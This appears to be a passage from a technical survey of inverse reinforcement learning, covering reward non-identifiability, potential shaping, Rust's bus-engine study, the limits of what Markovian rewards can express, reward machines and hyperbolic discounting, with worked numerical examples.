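Other rewards that fit the original behaviour give different predictions, depending on how much more the observer's chosen v assigns to B than to T. A difference of 0 gives 83.0%, the true difference of 2.765 gives 28.9%, and a difference of −1 gives 92.3%. By choosing v, an observer could defend any probability strictly between 0 and 100% with a reward that fits the old data perfectly.

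Rawat and Rust describe a more physical case from work by Fu and colleagues in 2018. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy against a classifier, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The classifier's output serves as the reward, and it depends on the transitions during training. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant this way and then disabled two of its legs, and the ant failed completely. Adversarial IRL, a related method, learns a separate shaping term to absorb the part of the reward that depends on the dynamics. With the reward this method recovered, the disabled ant learned to crawl. This result is encouraging, but the proof that the separation works covers only deterministic transitions and state-only rewards, so the method is not a general solution.

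### Why shaping is harmless at only one discount factor

Replacing the original reward with the log-policy reward is a case of potential shaping. Designers of reinforcement learning systems use shaping to guide a learner with extra rewards, and they need to know which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, does not change the optimal policies in any environment.

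This is because the added terms cancel along any path. At the first step the agent receives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). At the second it receives γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and the −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. If Φ is bounded, the discounted sum of the added terms approaches −Φ(s₀) as the path gets longer. The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so the extra rewards give it no reason to act differently. The entropy bonus does not depend on Φ, so the argument also holds for an entropy-regularised agent.

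The cancellation needs the γ in the shaping term to match the γ with which the agent discounts. If the agent discounts by γ′ instead, the added rewards sum to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′) × [Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent then behaves as if entering a state s′ gave an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), which can change its choices. The previous section gave an example of shaping that is harmless at γ = 0.9. It adds −0.9 to the reward for moving from A to B, and 1 to the reward for either action at B. For an agent with γ = 0.3, the later 1 is worth only 0.3 at A, so the shaping lowers the value of moving to B by 0.6. The agent's chance of choosing B falls from 51.8% with the original reward to 37.1% with the shaped one.

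van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the log-policy reward is the true reward shaped by the agent's own value function, so Φ = V. The shaping pays the agent at each step for the discounted value of where it is going and charges it for the value of where it is. A myopic agent can therefore act like a planner, because the immediate reward already includes the results of the planning.

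Ng, Harada and Russell can guarantee the same behaviour in every environment because their shaping term depends on the state the agent reaches. If the observer knew Φ and wrote the reward as r(s,a,s′), the reward for taking the road would switch from the value of B to the value of T after the diversion. The log-policy reward depends only on the state and the action, so it contains an average over the old transitions and fails after the diversion. An observer who has never seen anyone travel from A to T has no data from which to learn the corrected reward.

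### A demonstrator who never makes mistakes

A perfect planner's behaviour reveals less than that of an entropy-regularised agent, which sometimes chooses badly. The perfect planner's choices show only which action is best, while how often the entropy-regularised agent takes each action also shows how much better one action is than another.

Cao and colleagues give two degenerate rewards for this case. One is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. The other, the counterpart of the log-policy reward, is positive for the action the agent takes in each state and zero for all others. An agent that follows the observed policy collects the positive reward at every step, so it gains nothing by looking ahead, and the policy is optimal at any discount factor.

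Even a sensible restriction on the rewards leaves a wide range of possible values. Suppose the observer knows that the small prize is worth 1, that γ = 0.9 and that only the two prizes carry rewards. The perfect agent goes to B and then to L, so 0.81 times the value of the large prize must exceed 0.9, which means the large prize is worth more than about 1.11. Values of 2, 3 and 300 fit this behaviour equally well.

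### The discount factor in econometrics

Economists met the same problem because they wanted to estimate patience as well as preferences. Kang proves that dynamic discrete choice is equivalent to entropy-regularised IRL, so the economists' results apply to IRL without change. The central negative result is that, without further restrictions, observed choice probabilities do not determine the reward, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about transitions. Rawat and Rust credit this result to several works, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

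The choice probabilities determine differences between action values. At A, the action value of going to B exceeds that of going to S by 1.589, the logarithm of the ratio of 83.0% to 17.0%. The observer learns this difference but not how much of it comes from immediate rewards and how much from future ones.

A common remedy is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. Readers of online serialised fiction can always stop, for example, and Lee and colleagues set the payoff from stopping to zero in a 2026 study cited by Rawat and Rust. If the discount factor and transitions are also known, the anchor determines all the other rewards. If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but its predictions may be wrong.

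Anchors do not identify the discount factor. Suppose that in the two-prize example the observer somehow knows five of the seven rewards correctly: 0 for going from A to S, 0 for going from B to T, and the rewards in S, L and T. Only the rewards for stepping from A to B and from B to L are unknown. Each assumed discount factor then gives a different pair of rewards, and every pair reproduces the 83.0% and the 93.7% exactly:

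| Assumed γ | Inferred reward, A to B | Inferred reward, B to L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.589 | 2.7 |

The less patient the observer assumes the agent is, the more the observer has to conclude that it likes the steps themselves. The agent in the bottom row enjoys the walk to the large prize and doesn't think about the prize.

If the observer also knew that the agent likes the steps to B and S equally, only γ = 0.9 would fit. Economists use restrictions of this general sort to estimate patience. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor, if the agent's beliefs about transitions are correct. The evidence about patience then depends on the restriction as much as on the choices. Many researchers prefer to assume a discount factor, and van der Laan and colleagues do so explicitly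 for this reason.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The best-known attempt to test whether a real person was planning ahead is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Zurcher had to decide when to replace ageing engines. Replacing an engine early wastes money, but replacing it late risks breakdowns that annoy passengers. This is a planning problem because the cost comes immediately and the benefits arrive over several years.

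Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. The engines that Zurcher replaced had been in use for an average of about five years and more than 200,000 miles. Rust fitted his model to the 104 most recently acquired buses, for which he also had replacement costs, averaging $8,062 per engine.

In the model, Zurcher chooses each month whether to keep or replace each engine. Replacement has a fixed cost and resets the engine's mileage to zero, which is plausible because Zurcher considered rebuilt engines at least as good as new ones. The monthly cost of running an engine, including lost goodwill from breakdowns, rises linearly with mileage. Random logit shocks account for the variation in his choices. Rust fitted the model once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, which gives a cost ten years away almost 99% of the weight of a cost today, and once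 with a discount factor of 0.

| Buses | Log-likelihood, γ = 0.9999 | Log-likelihood, γ = 0 | p-value for γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1–3 (67 buses) | −2708.37 | −2710.75 | 0.029 |
| Group 4 (37 buses) | −3304.16 | −3306.03 | 0.053 |
| All 104 | −6055.25 | −6061.64 | 0.0004 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, so the forward-looking model did better in every sample, and Rust rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher was myopic. The margin was modest within each set of buses and large only in the pooled sample, where the model assumes that all the buses had the same costs. But a new engine cost about a quarter more in groups 1–3 than in group 4, and Zurcher replaced the engines in group 3 over a year earlier on average.

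Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, re-estimated the models and got similar results. Ferrall found that the original code had rounded mileage up instead of down in the months when Zurcher replaced an engine. Correcting this changed the estimates slightly and barely affected the test results, with corrected p-values of 0.029, 0.052 and 0.0003. Dividing mileage into 175 steps instead of 90 also made almost no difference.

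The assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage matters much more. In a myopic version of the model, the log odds of replacing an engine equal its extra running cost this month, compared with a new engine, minus the cost of replacement. If running costs could follow any curve, an observer could infer the curve directly from the observed odds at each mileage, and the myopic model would fit perfectly. The forward-looking model would fit equally well with a different curve, however many bus records were collected. Rust's data therefore reject only the combination of myopia and straight-line costs. With straight-line costs, the myopic log odds must also rise in a straight line, whereas the value function in the forward-looking model can make them curve, so the rejection depends on how the log odds of replacement curved with mileage.

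The two fits also imply very different running costs. The estimates for all 104 buses can be converted into dollars using the average replacement cost of $8,062. Each of the 90 mileage steps then adds about $2.17 to the monthly cost of running an engine in the forward-looking model, and about $78 in the myopic model. Under the myopic model, an engine halfway up the scale would cost almost $3,500 a month more to run than a new one, enough to pay for a replacement in under three months. It is hard to believe that a manager with over 20 years of experience would accept that, and this seems a better reason than the p-values to think Zurcher was planning. Actual running costs could have tested this directly, but Rust had no data on them or on breakdowns.

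### Predictions that do not depend on the reward

For some purposes, the lack of identification matters less than the diverted road suggests. If every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same answer to a question, the observer can answer it without knowing which reward is right. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, which found that predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the observer's restrictions, but that important classes of predictions are robust to them.

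van der Laan and colleagues prove two results of this kind for entropy-regularised agents. The first concerns comparisons between policies. For a given discount factor and given transitions, all rewards that fit the behaviour differ only by shaping, and shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference in value between two policies is therefore the same for all of these rewards, and the observer can compute it from the log-policy reward.

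In the two-prize example, always going through B to L is worth 2.43 from A under the true reward, and always going to S is worth 0.9, a difference of 1.53. Under the log-policy reward, the values are −0.244 and −1.774, and the difference is again 1.53. So an observer who knows that γ = 0.9 can work out how much more the agent gains from the first plan than from the second, even though the log-policy reward assigns no value to the large prize. The observer cannot learn the value of either plan on its own.

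Their second result covers changes that remove some of the agent's options, such as taking an item off a treatment menu. After such a change, all the rewards that fit at the agent's own discount factor predict the same new behaviour. In the example from the first section, closing the way from B to L leaves only the move from B to T, which has a log-policy reward of −2.765, so V(B) falls from 0 to −2.765. With γ = 0.9, the action value of going to B becomes −0.186 − 2.489 = −2.674, against −1.774 for going to S. The chance of choosing B is then 28.9% and the loss in V(A) is 1.433, both the same as for the true agent.

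Diverting the road to B and closing the way to L have the same effect on the true agent, but an observer can predict only the effect of the closure from the agent's old behaviour. After the closure, every remaining move still leads where it did before, and the observer has seen the agent choose among those moves. The diversion, however, creates a journey from A to T that nobody has observed. Van der Laan and colleagues accordingly warn that their result generally fails if the transitions or the discount factor change.

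Where the result applies, the answers depend only on the observed policy and the transition probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues can therefore estimate these answers with flexible machine-learning methods and still give valid confidence intervals, without assuming a particular form for the reward.

The observer must still know the agent's discount factor, which the original behaviour does not reveal. The table shows the predicted chance of choosing B at A when the observer uses the log-policy reward with different assumed discount factors:

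| Assumed γ | Road from A to B diverted to T | Way from B to L closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 83.0% | 55.1% |
| 0.9 | 83.0% | 28.9% |
| True agent | 28.9% | 28.9% |

Any other reward that fits the original choices at the same assumed γ would give the same figure for the closure as the log-policy reward. The closure therefore also tests for foresight. A myopic agent at A would not react to it, because its immediate options are unchanged, while a planner would start to avoid B. If the chance of B dropped to 28.9%, an observer could still find a myopic reward that explained the new behaviour. But that reward would have to assign different numbers from the original one to the same two steps from A, so no single myopic reward could explain both sets of choices.

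## The view that some goals need a reward with memory

The value function explains how an agent with a Markovian reward can care about the future, but it doesn't explain behaviour that depends on the past. If a courier turns left because of a parcel collected ten minutes ago, an observer who knows only the courier's location can't explain the turn. On the third view, many ordinary goals depend on the past in this way, and an observer who looks only for Markovian rewards will miss them.

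An entropy-regularised agent with a Markovian reward and a fixed discount factor follows a stationary policy, so its choices in a given state don't depend on how it got there. An agent that always takes the best action could use its history only to choose between equally good actions. If an agent's choices in one state vary with the route it took there, the observer's description of the state usually leaves out something the agent cares about.

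### A letter in the corridor

Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it either picks up a letter or walks past it. A corridor leads to a junction, with a post room on the left and the exit on the right. The agent earns 3 for turning left with the letter or right without it, and nothing otherwise. The observer's state records only the agent's location, so the junction is the same state whether or not the agent has the letter.

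With a weight of 1 on randomness, an agent carrying the letter turns left with probability 20.09 ÷ 21.09, or 95.3%, and an agent without it turns left 4.7% of the time. The junction has the same value with or without the letter, so the agent picks up the letter in half of the runs.

| Run | Agent | Markovian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the letter, turns left | 47.6% | 25% |
| Picks up the letter, turns right | 2.4% | 25% |
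| Walks past, turns left | 2.4% | 25% |
| Walks past, turns right | 47.6% | 25% |

The Markovian fit exactly matches the frequency of each separate action. The agent picks up the letter half the time and turns left half the time. But the fitted reward makes both turns equally good, so the observer concludes that the agent doesn't care where it ends up. More runs wouldn't correct this conclusion, because the agent would still turn left half the time.

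The observer can see the plan after sorting the turns by what happened in the hall. A model that does this has a log-likelihood about 0.50 higher per run than the Markovian fit, so it typically makes ten runs about 150 times as probable.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through a Markovian reward. They defined a task in three ways:

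- a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn the same return from the start state while every other policy earns less
- a partial ordering of policies, which their returns must reproduce
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for example one that prefers reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty

They considered deterministic policies in a finite environment with a given discount factor. For each definition, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markovian reward.

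Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. The letter problem has the same structure. Let c be the reward for picking up the letter minus the reward for walking past, and let d be the discounted reward for turning left minus that for turning right. Measured from the return for walking past and turning right, the four policies earn:

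| | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the letter | c + d | c |
| Walks past | d | 0 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies, in the top left and bottom right, add up to c + d, as do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. Abel and colleagues explain that a Markovian reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which of the best actions the agent takes in another.

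The same problem affects an instruction such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going up and going left are both optimal in every cell, an agent that alternates between them does equally well.

Abel and colleagues also tried a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may receive different amounts of reward as long as each receives more than every unacceptable policy. This helps with some tasks, such as one in which an agent may do anything except take the second action in both states. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second makes the forbidden policy the worst, although the other three do not tie. The letter task fails the looser standard too, because the argument from the two sums still applies.

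For any given task and environment, Abel and colleagues can find a suitable reward or show that there is none. Their procedure uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are its expected discounted visits to each state and action. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
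2. Compute the expected discounted visits for the acceptable policies and for these neighbours.
3. Use linear programming to find the rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and put every neighbour below them by the largest possible margin ε.
4. If ε is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, no Markovian reward expresses the task.

Checking the neighbours is enough because one can improve any policy one state at a time until it is optimal. Improving an unacceptable policy into an acceptable one this way must include a step at a neighbour. That neighbour earns at least as much as the starting policy and less than the acceptable ones, so the starting policy also earns less than the acceptable ones.

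In the letter task, equal returns for the acceptable policies require c + d = 0. The two neighbours require c ≤ −ε and d ≤ −ε. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2ε, so ε cannot be positive and no such reward exists.

Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markovian reward, and sets with less similar policies were less likely to have one. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but people's goals are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these results how often Markovian rewards fail to capture people's goals.

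### One optimal policy or a whole ordering

The difficulty would almost disappear if expressing a task only meant making one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, 2024) point out that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some Markovian reward, such as one that favours the policy's action in every state.

They also show that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markovian reward exactly when it consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. The letter task fails this condition because both actions would have to be permitted in the hall and both at the junction, which would also allow the two unacceptable combinations.

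By the same condition, no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. This limit does not apply to maximum-entropy methods, since a constant reward gives an entropy-regularised agent exactly that policy. However, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering, similar to the one in the letter task, that neither Markovian rewards nor regularised reinforcement learning can produce. The entropy bonus does not help with such orderings because deterministic policies all have zero entropy, so the bonus cannot separate them.

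These results are therefore compatible with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which guarantees a reward for a single stationary policy. An observer who only wants to reproduce such a policy can ignore orderings. Even that observer cannot reproduce the letter agent's policy, because it is not stationary in the recorded state.

Orderings matter when the reward is used to evaluate behaviour that the agent did not choose. Skalse and Abate prefer to define tasks by orderings because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must rank the imperfect policies it does find. An observer also needs the ranking to know how much worse off a person would be under another plan.

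### Several objectives, risk and possibility

With tasks defined as orderings, Skalse and Abate examined three classes of goals that people plausibly have.

The first class combines several objectives. They proved that a Markovian reward can express such a combination only if it amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose one plan scores 4 for health and 0 for income, another scores 0 and 4, and tossing a coin between them gives expected scores of 2 and 2. Someone who ranks plans by their lowest expected score prefers the coin toss. Under a weighted sum, the coin toss gets the average of the two plans' totals, so it cannot beat both. The result also means that a Markovian reward cannot express strict priorities between objectives, or the goal of maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold, except in degenerate cases.

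The second class involves risk. Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility that flattens out as the total grows. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way and γ is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. The usual risk-averse utilities preserve the ranking but are not linear in the return, so no Markovian reward can express them.

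If an agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings, its choice can depend on what it has already earned. With nothing earned so far, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66, so the agent refuses the gamble. With 25 already earned, the figures are 5.477 and 5.500, so it accepts. An observer who does not record past earnings would see the agent's choice change for no apparent reason.

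The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including many that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if only one path leads to each state, the designer can build any curve into the reward, because the state determines how much the agent has earned so far. The designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write that reward, and the reward would stop working in a different environment.

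Their third class consists of modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can penalise the states from which the agent cannot return. But someone has to work out which states those are, and no single reward penalises the right states in every environment.

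Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, raise a similar objection to Markovian rewards. In their example, an agent should reach a goal without first touching a bad state. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, the penalty for the bad state must exceed 0.16 if a certain transition has probability 0.1, and 0.48 if that probability is 0.3. The required penalty depends on the environment, but 0.5 would work in both cases. Abel and colleagues prove the stronger result that some tasks have a suitable Markovian reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

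### When preferences allow a Markovian reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which a goal has a Markovian reward. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and start with the four standard axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if it is indifferent between them.
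- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee that every history has a utility u and that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. One can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u, but this reward may depend on the entire history.

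For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t comes before both A and B. The axiom requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ between steps. An earlier step can shrink a preference about what follows, but it cannot reverse it. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a Markovian reward with this kind of discounting.

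The letter agent breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be turning left and B turning right. The utility of A minus the utility of B is 3 after the agent picks up the letter and −3 after it walks past. Under the axiom, each difference would have to equal u(A) − u(B) multiplied by a nonnegative number, which is impossible because the differences have opposite signs. Preferences that reverse as a reward draws near also break this axiom, because adding the same delay before both options changes which one the person prefers.

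The axioms also show which failures memory can fix. The risk-averse agent satisfies the first four axioms, so a reward that depends on past earnings describes it correctly. The person who ranks plans by their worst expected score violates independence, because they prefer the coin toss to both of the plans it mixes. No reward can reproduce that preference, even with a complete memory, because the expected reward of the coin toss is always an average of the two plans' expected rewards and so cannot exceed both.

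Memory doesn't help with modal goals either, since a record of what happened does not include what could have happened. It also doesn't help someone who can't rank justice against mercy at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that rewards can only encode goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

### Inferring a reward machine

A reward machine is a common way to give a reward a small memory. It is a finite-state machine that reads a label at each step, such as "coffee" or "office", moves to a new internal state and outputs a reward. In the letter problem, it would need one internal state for "has the letter" and another for "does not".

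Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour alone. For each candidate machine, their method pairs every state of the environment with every internal state of the machine. The reward is Markovian on these pairs, so the method can compute action values in the usual way. It then calculates how probable the demonstrations are for an agent that usually takes the better action. A prior favours machines with few rewards and few changes of internal state.

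The method then searches for the most probable machine by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Early in the search, it changes many parts of the machine at once, because changing one part at a time left the search stuck at poor solutions.

Topper and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds. In the first, the agent must reach a charging station while avoiding lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off before reaching the station. In the second, it delivers coffee to an office, and in the third, it can choose between weak coffee, worth 1, and strong coffee, worth 2.

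| Task | Internal states | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the expert on two tasks because the expert was deliberately noisy, whereas the learner fully optimised the reward it had inferred. This is good evidence that the inferred machines lead to the right behaviour in the same grid worlds, but weaker evidence that they match the true machines, since different rewards can have the same optimal policy.

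Topper and colleagues also simplified the problem by assuming that the observer already knows the labels, the number of internal states and the possible reward values. Even then, the search space grows quickly with the number of internal states. With three labels and two possible rewards, there are 4,096 ways to fill in a machine with two internal states and about 69 billion for one with four.

### Subgoals and delayed rewards

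Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL* (hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning), use a simpler memory that records which subgoals the agent has reached. The method assumes that the agent earns a reward only after reaching an unknown series of subgoals in the right order.

The method finds moments when the pattern of motion changes, such as when a parking car switches from driving forward to reversing. Changes that occur in similar places across the demonstrations become subgoals. The method then adds one yes-or-no entry per subgoal to the state and applies maximum-entropy IRL to the enlarged state. Because each entry can switch on only after the previous one, ten subgoals require eleven memory states.

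Krishnan and colleagues measured how well an agent learned to park in simulation using rewards recovered from five demonstrations. After 1,250 episodes, it parked successfully 93% of the time with HIRL and 60% with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. When they hid the car's speed from the agent, the success rates after 2,000 episodes were 86% with HIRL and under 10% with ordinary IRL. The paper's summary table gives ordinary IRL a best score of 0.44 on this hidden-speed version, so the size of the gap there is uncertain.

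In the version where the agent can see its speed, the state already contains what it needs, and HIRL helps by supplying rewards along the way. In the other version the speed is hidden, so the right action depends on the past and memory becomes necessary. There, marking the subgoals without any IRL scored 0.93, against 0.96 for the full method, which suggests that most of the full method's performance came from the subgoals.

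The extra structure can also slow learning. In a maze with only one route, where ordinary IRL already revealed the path, learning took 60% longer with HIRL.

### Rewards that switch

An animal may look for water, then explore, then go home, without any visible sign that its goal has changed. *Inverse reinforcement learning with switching rewards and history dependency for characterizing animal behaviors* introduces SWIRL, a method that divides a long recording into shorter stretches, each with its own reward, and models the animal's decisions as depending on its earlier behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

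*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) lets the reward weights change over time. Its method first learns weights that describe the animal's choices, then subtracts the discounted value of the next states to get the reward weights. This subtraction is the rearranged soft Bellman equation again, so the recovered reward weights depend on the assumed discount factor.

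The paper tests the method on simulations with known rewards, then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. The value function is tractable only in problems with discrete states, so the paper checks the recovered rewards by plotting them for those problems. For real mice, there is no true reward to compare the recovered rewards with.

Switching between rewards can also explain the same data as a reward with memory. Suppose the letter agent decides at the start of each run either to deliver a letter or to leave, with equal probability. If it is delivering, it almost always picks up the letter and then turns left 95.3% of the time. If it is leaving, it almost always walks past the letter and turns right just as often. Each intention has a Markovian reward, and together they produce nearly the same four percentages as the reward with memory. An observer could tell the two apart by taking the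 letter away in the corridor. An agent that responds to the letter would then turn right, while one with a fixed intention to deliver would still turn left.

### Adding the history to the state

Defenders of Markovian rewards reply that if the letter matters, the observer should include it in the state. The junction then becomes two states, one with the letter and one without, and a Markovian reward function can give a reward of 3 for turning left in the first and for turning right in the second. Reward machines and HIRL also run ordinary IRL calculations on an enlarged state. For the risk-averse agent, the state would include its total earnings, and the reward for each step would be the increase in the square root of that total.

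The reply is correct for any reward that depends on history. But if the state contains the entire history, no state ever recurs within a run, and almost any behaviour can be described as a fixed rule for choosing actions in each state. The claim that a Markovian reward is enough then holds for nearly every agent, so it is not very informative about any of them. It becomes informative only if the observer limits which parts of the history the state includes, and that choice is a hypothesis about what the agent cares about.

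A larger memory also needs more data. Recording twenty yes-or-no events would split the junction into 1,048,576 states, so even a million runs would average less than one visit to each. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, avoid this by looking for the smallest reward machine that fits. They start with two internal states and add another only if the same step still appears to earn different rewards. But their method has to observe the rewards, which an IRL observer cannot do.

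Each added state also adds a value that potential shaping can vary. With γ = 0.9, lowering the assumed value of the junction with the letter by 1 adds 0.9 to the reward for picking up the letter and subtracts 1 from the reward for either turn while carrying it. The agent then appears to enjoy picking up letters and dislike carrying them. This ambiguity does not arise if the state omits the letter, because picking it up and walking past it then lead to the same state, so the two actions must have equal rewards if the agent chooses them equally often.

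## The view that the planner must be inferred along with the reward

Putting the letter into the state changes what the reward can depend on, but not how the agent plans. The agent still discounts exponentially, so each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. It also searches as far ahead as it needs to and knows how its environment works. People often do none of these things. The fourth view holds that an observer who assumes they do will attribute quirks of planning to the reward, so the observer has to infer the planner as well.

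### A plan that its maker abandons

Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to illustrate behavior that exponential discounting can't explain. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because bringing both payments 30 days closer multiplies their values by the same factor.

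Hyperbolic discounting does allow the switch. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt), where k is a constant. With k = 1 and steps of a day, thirty days before the $100 is due, it is worth $3.23 and the $110, due a day later, is worth $3.44. On the day the $100 is due, it is worth its full value and the $110 is worth $55.

Skalse and Abate (2025) use a small example of the same kind in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person at the desk of a gym can buy a membership or go home. After buying, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise they enjoy the benefits one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), so it counts in full now, half at the next step and a third at the step after that.

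At the desk, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. The rewards have stayed the same and the person has learned nothing new, but the best plan has changed. "The optimal policy" therefore has no single meaning here, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

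- A resolute agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent works out the best plan afresh at every step and assumes that it will carry the plan out. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will really do later and takes the best action given that prediction. It foresees that it would pay and then go home, which is worth −1, so it goes home without buying.

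With exponential discounting the three agents behave identically, which is why most work on IRL has not had to choose between them.

A resolute agent with a Markovian reward can also look as though its reward depended on the past. Suppose that in some state it can take 2 at once or 3 a step later. If it starts there, it takes the 2, because the delayed 3 is worth only 3/2. If it gets there two steps after the start, the discount weights are 1/3 and 1/4, and it waits for the 3, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. An observer who records only the state would see the choice vary with the past, as it did at the junction in the letter problem.

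The naïve and sophisticated agents don't keep track of time in this way. Skalse and Abate add noise to their choices with the same exponential rule as for the entropy-regularised agent, except that these agents ignore their own future noise. With a noise weight of 1, the gym example gives these probabilities:

| Agent | Buys a membership | Exercises after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 73.1% | 26.9% |
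| Sophisticated | 26.9% | 26.9% |

An observer can explain the naïve agent's figures perfectly with exponential discounting, as the theorem of Cao and colleagues suggests. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and the same kind of noise, and knows the rewards for the benefits and for going home. The observer infers from the 26.9% that exercising is worth 1 less than going home. The benefits are worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 at that point, so the reward for exercising must be −28. The observer infers from the 73.1% that buying is worth 1 more than going home. An exponential discounter with these rewards would expect to go home after buying, so the purchase itself must have a reward of 1.

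The observer concludes that this person likes buying gym memberships and finds exercise almost twice as unpleasant as they really do. Both errors come from assuming the wrong planner, and more data would only make the observer more confident in them.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Suppose the observer does know that the agent is naïve and knows its discount function, the rule that gives the weight of a reward at each delay. As with exponential discounting, one number per state remains free, and any choice of these numbers corresponds to some reward (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 7). Theorem 6 covers sophisticated agents.

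The resulting freedom in choosing the reward is a version of potential shaping, but it has no simple formula. The alternative rewards depend on the kind of agent and must be computed backwards from the end of the episode, so the theorems cover environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate have no equivalent characterisation for resolute agents, whose choices can depend on the time.

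If the cost of exercising in the gym example were 10 instead of 16 and the benefits were 18 instead of 30, exercising after buying would still be worth −10 + 9 = −1. The sophisticated agent would still expect to go home after buying, so it would behave the same way, and an observer could not distinguish these rewards from the true ones with any amount of data. The naïve agent plans at the desk to exercise, so it would now value the full plan at −1 − 5 + 6 = 0 and buy a membership only half the time. To fit the naïve agent with these rewards, the observer would also have to set the cost of membership to zero.

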